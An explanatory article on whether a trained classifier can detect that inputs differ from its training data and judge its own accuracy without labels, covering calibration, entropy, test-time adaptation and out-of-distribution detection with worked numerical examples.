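# Can a trained model supervise itself on inputs unlike its training data?

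## The question and the ideas it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labelled examples and works best on new photographs that resemble them, but new photographs often don't. Researchers call a mismatch between the data a model trained on (the source data) and the data it now receives (the target data) a distribution shift, and it usually makes the model less accurate.

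Fog is a good example of how inputs can differ from a model's training data. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training, and ResNet-50 is a standard network for classifying them. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 trained only on clear pictures labels 76.1% of clear test pictures correctly (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). They also built ImageNet-C, a copy of the test pictures with 15 types of simulated damage at five strengths each. Its fog comes from an algorithm that draws a different cloud over every image, leaving the correct label unchanged. A ResNet-50's accuracy is 46.7% in medium fog, according to *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), and 24.4% in the heaviest fog, according to *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022).

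Now suppose the fog rolls in and nobody supplies labels. All that remains is the network, the foggy pictures and the network's own answers. Is that enough for it to notice the problem and correct itself? This is really three questions:

1. Can the model tell that an input is unlike its training data?
2. Can it tell how likely its answer is to be right?
3. Can it tell which change to its weights would make its answers better?

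Saying that a network can "tell" what is true means only that a quantity computed from its outputs or internal activations, without labels, tracks the truth.

An input can be unfamiliar without the model's answer being doubtful, and an answer can be doubtful when the input is familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the research on detecting unfamiliar inputs treats the two as the same thing. Its example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence. The classifier can also be uncertain about an ordinary picture that is ambiguous between two labels.

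An input can also be unfamiliar and easy. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a classifier on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C to smaller pictures from ten classes. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, accuracy fell from 86.9% at the mildest strength to 56.5% at the strongest. In the lightest fog, though, the classifier was still right at least 90% of the time. An alarm that flagged all of these pictures would have detected the fog correctly but would have been nearly useless for predicting errors.

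Correcting an answer requires even more information. Suppose a network with 1,000 labels somehow had the information that its answer has a 30% chance of being right. If there were only two labels, the other would have a 70% chance and be the better choice, but with 1,000 there are 999 other candidates. Even the right label for one picture would not determine how to change the weights, because many different changes produce that label on that picture and some of them ruin the answers for other pictures.

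### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier puts out one raw score, or logit, for each label. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three labels with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With two labels, the difference between the logits is the log of the odds. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a difference of log 9, about 2.2, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to a difference of about 0.4. For this reason, people often use "logit" to mean the log-odds itself.

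The probabilities sum to one over the labels on the list, and the list includes "none of these" only if the model was trained with that label. The cat-and-dog classifier has no such label, so it has to divide all of its probability for the airplane between cat and dog.

A language model does the same thing with a much longer list, its vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words). It applies softmax to the logits of the whole vocabulary to get a probability for each possible next token. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty at each position in a text from this distribution. For a fact-checking task, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead applies softmax only to the logits of three candidate answers: supports, refutes and neutral. The result looks like the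 output of a three-class classifier, but the probabilities are relative to those three candidates and exclude whatever probability the model gave to other tokens.

Token probabilities work as answer probabilities when one token is the whole answer, such as the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice question. They work less well for open questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of one answer is split across many wordings. They sample many responses, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share as the probability of the top answer.

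### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its top answer. Entropy measures how spread out the whole set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log p

For two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, H = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.33, using natural logarithms. At 0.6 and 0.4, H is about 0.67, close to the two-answer maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.69, which occurs at an even split. If one answer has all the probability, H is zero. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is log 1,000, about 6.9.

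With two possible answers, confidence and entropy carry the same information. With more than two, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. Suppose the model gives its top label a probability of 0.6. If the other 0.4 is all on one label, the entropy is 0.67, the same as with two answers, and the model has narrowed the choice to two labels. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over 999 labels, the entropy is about 3.4, and the model favours one label but doesn't distinguish among the rest.

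Neither formula contains the true label, so both are useful when no labels are available, but neither can show whether an answer is right. A probability of 0.9 on the wrong label gives the same entropy as 0.9 on the right one. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, connects these numbers to accuracy. In the standard example, which Nakkiran and colleagues use, a calibrated classifier that is 80% confident on a set of inputs is correct on 80% of them. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate or useful, for example if it gives 10% to each of ten equally common classes.

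*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) sets out a matching idea for entropy. A model's entropy should equal its log loss on average, where the log loss of a prediction is minus the log of the probability it gave to the true answer. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible answers on many inputs. If its top answer is right 90% of the time, its average log loss is 0.33, the same as its entropy. If its top answer is right only 60% of the time, its average log loss is about 0.98, while its entropy is still 0.33. This gap is overconfidence, and detecting it requires labels.

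Calibration is also a property of a model and a data distribution together, and the definition in Nakkiran and colleagues depends on this. A classifier with the same weights can be well calibrated on clear photographs and poorly calibrated on foggy ones. Good calibration on the source data therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on shifted data.

### Three ways for data to shift

Fog changes the inputs but not the rule for labelling them. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reports that the large majority of methods for adapting a model in use deal with this case. Even in this case, changing the weights can't recover information that is missing from the input, as when fog is thick enough to hide the dog.

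In label shift, the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, give the example of a medical model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used for screening in a region where the disease is common. Each scan looks like those in the training data, but its correct probability of disease is different. Suppose the model is well calibrated on its balanced data and gives a scan a 0.2 chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. If diseased patients outnumber healthy ones by 4 to 1 among those being screened, the odds for that scan become even, and the correct probability is 0.5.

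The right answer for a given input can also change, which is called concept shift. In an example from Maharana and colleagues, road-surface features that meant "safe" on dry days mean "unsafe" in the wet. New rules for the people who label the data would have the same effect.

A model that supervises itself using only unlabelled inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs keep the distribution they had in training. The inputs, and everything the model computes from them, are the same whether or not the answers have changed, so information about the change has to come from outside the model.

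Real shifts don't always fit these distinctions. The make-up of a class can change, as when "car" meant mostly sedans in training and now means trucks. New classes, such as "airplane", can also appear. No label on the list is then correct, and the only useful thing the model can do is flag the input. Still, the distinctions matter in practice. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a comparison of ways to update a model that matches pictures with text, found no method that was best across all shifts. Under label shift, the methods performed fairly steadily but failed to exploit the uneven class frequencies.

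### What there is to learn from

How hard a model is to repair depends on what data is available. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) classifies the options by the data they require and names the strictest one "fully test-time adaptation".

| Setting | Source data | Target data | What drives the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Inputs with labels | Errors against the true labels |
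| Domain adaptation | Inputs with labels | Inputs only | Errors on source labels, plus a comparison of source and target inputs |
| Test-time training | Inputs with labels, during a modified training run | Inputs only | A side task learned in training, such as recognising how far a picture has been turned |
| Fully test-time adaptation | None | Inputs only | Whatever one can compute from the model and the new inputs |

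If some of the foggy pictures had labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning. If the clear source pictures were still available, one could train the network to represent clear and foggy pictures alike. The case considered here is fully test-time adaptation, which uses neither labels nor source pictures. Source-free domain adaptation works with the same information, but it goes through the entire target set before the model is put into use, while test-time adaptation updates the model as inputs arrive. In experiments, researchers have the true labels but use them only to score the model's answers.

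The strict setting arises in practice for several reasons, which Wang and colleagues list. The maker may release a model without its training data to save bandwidth or to protect privacy or profits. Reprocessing that data may take too much computation. A model in use also has to keep answering before anyone can collect and label the new inputs.

The easiest substitute for the missing labels is the model's own output. A pseudo-label is a prediction treated as if it were the true label, and self-training means training a model on its own pseudo-labels. Suppose a network gives a foggy picture 0.6 for "fox" and 0.4 for "dog". The pseudo-label is "fox", and a training step on it raises the probability of "fox" for that picture and, because the network uses the same weights for every picture, probably for similar ones too. The step helps if the animal is a fox, but it is the same step if the animal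 is a dog, in which case it reinforces the mistake.

A model might still be able to supervise itself because its errors are not spread evenly. On corrupted pictures, Wang and colleagues found lower error rates among predictions with lower entropy, so training on a model's most confident answers might improve the rest. The risk is that training on mistakes reinforces them. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that entropy and confidence work as training signals only if the model stays reasonably calibrated on the target inputs, and pseudo-labels only if the initial ones are reliable. A model therefore has little to learn from its own answers unless it can tell the good ones from the bad, and that ability is in doubt in fog.

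A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, computed from the weights and the picture, so it adds no outside information about what the picture shows. Any improvement has to come from the new pictures taken together, or from information that the weights already hold but the predictions on foggy pictures don't use. Wang and colleagues note that the weights are the only remaining representation of the training data in this setting.

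## What a network stores about its training data, and whether it can recognise unfamiliar inputs

A trained network doesn't contain its training pictures, but it does contain numbers computed from them, some of which describe what ordinary training data looked like. Comparing a new input with these numbers gives a score for how unfamiliar the input is. Out-of-distribution detection uses such scores to flag inputs unlike the training data.

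### Four traces of the training data

Many image networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalization layers. During training, such a layer takes each internal feature, subtracts the feature's mean over the current batch of pictures and divides by its standard deviation. The layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances, which it uses after training. These averages record how strong each feature usually was on the training data and how much it varied. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) scores how unfamiliar a new picture is by measuring how far its average activation in each feature lies from the stored mean, which takes little extra computation.

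The stored statistics can also do harm. *ReAct* (2021) reports that applying them to unfamiliar images can cause abnormally high activations, which is one reason networks are overconfident on such images. Normalizing a batch of unfamiliar images with its own statistics, as some adaptation methods do, made the activations look ordinary again.

Another trace is the average embedding of each class. An embedding is the vector by which a network represents an input internally, usually taken from the layer just before the logits. These averages are not among the weights, so somebody has to compute them while the training data is still at hand and pass them on with the model. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

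D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the embedding of the input, μ_c is the average embedding for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much embeddings vary around their class averages in each direction. Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a gap between e(x) and μ_c in directions where the training data varied little. For example, a gap of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in a direction with a variance of 4, but adds 4 in a direction with a variance of 0.25.

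The logits imply a measure of familiarity too, as Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out. Write f_y(x) for the logit of label y. Their idea was to read the exponentiated logit as an unnormalized joint density of picture and label:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total over all possible pictures and labels equal to one. Summing over the labels leaves the density of the picture itself:

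p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

An energy-based model writes a density as exp(−E(x)) / Z, where E is the energy. Matching the two expressions gives

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

Low energy means high density, so high energy is a sign of an unfamiliar input. Nobody can compute the normalising constant Z in practice, but it is the same for every picture, so we can compare pictures without it. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's answers don't change.

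A picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 has an energy of −log 11.1, or about −2.4, where 11.1 is the sum of the logits' exponentials. For a second picture with logits 7, 6 and 5, the exponentials sum to 1,648 and the energy is about −7.4. Both pictures get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so they have the same confidence and entropy. But if density is proportional to e^(−energy), the second picture has e⁵, or about 148, times the density of the first. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a real example. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

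The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it would not change if all the logits for a picture rose or fell by the same amount. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, but the loss does not guarantee this. Grathwohl and colleagues added a second training objective to make p(x) behave like a density.

Language models need no such reinterpretation, because they learn to assign probabilities to text. The standard score is perplexity, which for a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N is

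PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

A text's perplexity is 4 if a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 100 if it gives every token 1/100. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes low perplexity as a classic sign that a text was in the training data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this link using OLMo, a family of models with public training data. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occur in that data.

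### Measuring detection

Two measures appear throughout this research. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen foreign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six unfamiliar datasets. Scoring inputs by energy instead of confidence reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but on images of textures it reduced the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a model to estimate density, but its density scores separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary classifier's confidence.

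### When foreign pictures get higher likelihoods

A generative model can rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones, even though it learns the distribution of the pictures themselves and so seems better suited than a classifier to recognising unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes the exact density of a picture, on CIFAR-10, whose pictures show animals and vehicles. They then tested it on house numbers from the SVHN dataset. New CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers scored 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture, meaning that Glow gave the house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. Grathwohl and colleagues report an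 AUROC of 0.05 for Glow on this pairing, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The result also held for other models and datasets. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing, and two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same pattern. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. But the effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

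Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variance. A one-dimensional example shows how lower variance can raise the likelihood. The log density of a standard normal distribution is a constant minus x²/2, so data with mean zero and variance v scores, on average, the constant minus v/2. Data with a variance of 0.5 therefore gets a higher average log-likelihood than samples from the distribution itself, which have a variance of 1. If this explanation is right, pulling pixels towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, and it did. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood.

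*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found more generally, across 12 datasets, that simpler images get higher likelihoods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment from the 2019 paper in which random noise is smoothed step by step, and its likelihood rises as it gets smoother. The 2019 paper proposes correcting for this by comparing an image's likelihood with the size of its compressed file, which is small for simple images.

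High density also differs from high probability. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away because there is far more volume at that distance. A model can therefore assign a very high density to an image it would almost never generate. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built a test on this idea in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The test checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so it can flag a likelihood for being too high. It detected the unfamiliar data in several of the hard cases. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that simple images lie near a low-dimensional surface, where the density can peak sharply but the volume is negligible.

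Normalization statistics can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) computed likelihoods once with the stored statistics and once with those of the current batch. The result for CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, while the result for SVHN rose from 2.44 to 11.10. The method needs a batch of inputs, so it can't assess a single image.

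Li and colleagues doubt that any such repair can work in general. The probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar and foreign values are equally common and follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, but the odds are about 7 to 1 that 2 is foreign and about 400 to 1 that −2 is familiar.

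### The critique of classifier-based detection

Li and colleagues' main target is detection with classifiers. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and training does nothing to preserve the rest. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple linear model with a penalty on large weights. Weights along a direction that carries no information about the label add to the penalty without improving predictions, so the best solution sets them to zero. An input that differs from the training data only along such directions therefore produces the same output as a familiar one.

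Li and colleagues show the same thing in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of the dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

To measure how much of the failure comes from missing information, one study trained a linear classifier to tell apart embeddings of ImageNet pictures and foreign pictures. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because it wouldn't have the foreign pictures in advance. Errors that remain even with this training suggest that the embeddings lack the information. For the largest model tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the error rate was still over 5% on a hard set of foreign classes. Ordinary detectors did a good deal worse, largely because they give equal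 weight to useful and useless directions of the embedding. Using the foreign data to choose the directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

Confidence did no better, with an average FPR@95 of 66.5% over 14 image models and three foreign datasets. The problem also appeared in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3% of the time on data like its training data, but at the 95% threshold a confidence test accepted as familiar 95.6% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 82.6% of pairs based on questions about Wikipedia.

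Popular remedies have the same problem. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain the weights are, but with enough training data that uncertainty shrinks towards zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on shifted pictures of the classes it was trained to recognise.

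*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) largely supports the critique. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear classifier given the right labels separated familiar from foreign inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. In one setting, a model learned to sort newsgroup posts from training data that included none from the Mac hardware group. Every unsupervised detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on posts from that group, against 0.88 for the classifier with labels.

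But Balachandran also shows that a flawed benchmark can cause a bad score. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a class of office memos. The memos had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Retraining without them raised the AUROC to 0.911.

Both papers suggest that missing information is often a smaller problem than finding the right directions in the embedding. The embedding contains much of what a detector needs, but those directions can't be found without examples of the foreign data. For models that detect objects in pictures, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) recommends reading the last layer before the ones built only for the known classes, since later layers can discard the information that distinguishes an unknown object.

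### Detection in recent models

Results for recent models depend heavily on the benchmark. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detection scores on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, and used the best-performing one for each dataset of unfamiliar images. The FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, was 1.2% on a set of plants, 16.9% on the hand-checked NINCO benchmark, and 65.0% on their own benchmark.

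Foreign pictures usually come from other collections, so a detector may succeed by picking up on differences between photographs that are unrelated to class. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead searched ImageNet's own validation set for mislabelled pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They found 655, including a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Of eight classifiers, DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion parameters, did best on these pictures but still accepted 64.4% of them. ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%.

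They also tested models that match pictures with text. With these models, one can supply names of other things alongside the names of the 1,000 classes, and flag a picture that matches the other names better. The table gives the FPR@95 for SigLIP2-g, the strongest of these models.

| Names supplied besides the 1,000 classes | Foreign pictures accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the classes, written by a language model | 51.3% |
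| The correct names of the foreign objects | 6.0% |

When given the correct names, the model separates nearly all of the foreign pictures, so its embeddings hold the information needed to distinguish them. In practice, nobody has those names in advance.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, and found that their accuracy on familiar pictures was a poor guide to how well they detected unfamiliar ones. Detection also depends on which features a network has learned to use. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) evaluated 40 detection methods, some of them on a classifier of skin lesions, which are red. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink marks on the skin than for black ones. Both inks are equally foreign to the classifier, but black ink looks less like the lesions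 it was trained on.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors, because models also make mistakes on familiar ones. ImageNet's test pictures resemble its training pictures, so the detector would accept nearly all of them. But the ResNet-50 that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested mislabels about 15% of these pictures, even when scored against corrected labels. Familiar-looking text can also cause problems. When Haller and colleagues translated statements into French and Spanish, perplexity did not measurably rise, but it became harder to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations.

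Conversely, unfamiliar inputs often get correct answers, as the pictures in the lightest fog did. *OODBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two-choice questions about pictures. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.7% on pictures the benchmark classes as familiar, and 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets it classes as unfamiliar. BART's acceptance of the image-caption pairs may be harmless too, since its three labels still apply to them.

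For some shifts, good performance makes detection harder. Li and colleagues point out that designers try to make networks insensitive to changes that leave the label the same. A classifier that coped perfectly with fog would give the same probabilities with and without it, so nobody could detect the fog from those probabilities. Flagging the input is still the right response to a new class, but with fog it is more useful to know whether the classifier's answer is still right.

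## How confidence and entropy behave when inputs shift

A classifier gives a probability with every answer, even on inputs unlike its training data, so the easiest way to judge whether an answer is still right is to look at that probability. Results from Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, made this look promising. Predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and average entropy rose with the strength of the corruption. It also rose with the log loss, which requires labels to compute.

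If average entropy rises with the strength of the corruption, it can be used to detect corruption without labels or source data. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) still cites both regularities as reasons for training a model to make its own predictions more certain. But both describe only relative order, so they don't establish whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

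### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank its answers well, with the more confident ones more often right, and still lose its calibration. Suppose a classifier with many labels, whose confidence is always 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, labels 1,000 pictures first in clear weather and then in fog.

| Confidence | Clear pictures | Share right | Foggy pictures | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 90% | 300 | 70% |
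| 0.7 | 200 | 70% | 300 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50% | 400 | 25% |

In fog, more confident answers are still more likely to be right, and average confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.68. But accuracy falls much further, from 82% to 44.5%.

The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into groups B by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the n predictions:

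ECE = Σ_B (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

The classifier's ECE is zero on the clear pictures. In fog it is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.235.

Ranking answers by confidence is enough to pick the 300 most reliable ones, but not to set a threshold in advance. If a rule accepts answers with a confidence of 0.9, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong in clear weather and 30% in fog. The model can count how many pictures fall at each confidence level, and methods for estimating accuracy without labels start from such counts, but it can't observe what share of its answers at each level is right.

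*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) tested text classifiers on new domains and new languages. A score that combined confidence with the Mahalanobis distance was consistently good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration was much weaker.

Under label shift, calibration can fail even when the model's confidence doesn't change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a case with two labels in which the positive label becomes more common. The model's predictions stay the same, but more of the inputs at each confidence level are now positive. Accuracy drops modestly, while the ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15. Entropy doesn't reveal the failure, because it is computed from the same predictions.

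### Calibration error grows with the shift

Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With two labels, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75 without changing the top answer. Choosing T requires labelled data, which in practice means source data held back from training.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration achieved this way holds when inputs shift. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online ads, and shifted its data by replacing some of the categories that describe each ad impression with random ones. One of the methods they compared was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting weights.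 If one network gives 0.9 to "fox" and another gives 0.9 to "dog", the average for each is about 0.5, so disagreement lowers confidence.

The table gives the ECE at the median shifted version and at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceed.

| Data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
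| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Calibration got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method, and good calibration on the source data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling helped on images, though less as the corruption grew, and on the ad data it was worse than no correction. This may be because no single correction suits every input. In the fog example, a confidence of 0.9 should drop to 0.7 in fog but stay at 0.9 in clear weather.

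On images, the methods had similarly low calibration errors when the corruption was weak, but ensembles were better calibrated than the other methods when it was stronger. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the ordinary one, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. On the ad data, the ensemble's calibration error was about the same as the plain network's.

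When an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier was trained on, any class it predicts is wrong, so its confidence should be low. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 10 classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time.

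### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 1 as the input moves far enough away, for a large class of networks built from linear layers and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the proof, they multiply an input x by a growing number α and track the logits.

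1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant.
2. The patterns of on and off units divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, so a straight path that leaves a region can't come back to it. The path αx must therefore reach a last region and stay there.
3. In that region, the logit of label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, with v_k and a_k fixed. The gap between the logits of labels k and l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l), which changes in proportion to α apart from a constant.
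4. For almost every x, one label has the steepest slope. Its lead over all the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The only further condition is that no two labels have identical slopes v_k in a region, and identical slopes would hardly ever occur in a normally trained network. With two labels and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of α, confidence is 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20, ignoring the constants. Temperature scaling only delays this rise in confidence, since dividing the logits by T makes the lead grow T times more slowly. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) supports the third step with a separate proof that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any direction from the origin.

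The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, but the construction still works well on images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%.

Less contrived inputs gave milder results. The same classifier's average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 pictures, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. Confidence on the unfamiliar images was lower, but still far above 0.1, the value for complete uncertainty among ten classes. Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered its confidence on house numbers to 0.26, but its confidence was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100 pictures, which look more like the training data.

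Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs moved away from the training data, a network's outputs drifted towards a constant. This constant is the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if it were used for every input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 0.1 for each class, which is the distribution with the highest possible entropy.

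They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly images but also product reviews, and tested them on shifts such as blur, sketches and photographs from other countries. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the training data from the shifted data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant.

Their explanation starts from what a layer does. It multiplies the incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which doesn't depend on the input:

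output of the layer = σ(Wφ + b)

Here σ is a function such as ReLU. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of a shifted input lie partly outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller. The features shrink further with each layer, until the biases dominate the output. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues measured smaller features in the later layers as they added rotation or noise. They also computed the networks' output with the features at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the constant.

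This would explain the rise in entropy that Wang and colleagues saw. The model can still be overconfident, because its outputs can drift toward the constant more slowly than its accuracy falls. The constant can also be a confident prediction. If 95% of the training scans were healthy, a classifier that drifted all the way would call every unfamiliar scan healthy with 95% confidence.

The training target also matters. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the score for each option in a task that gave 1 point for a right label, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average score is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. The network's predictions moved toward these averages as the pictures got stranger, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier on the same task almost never abstained.

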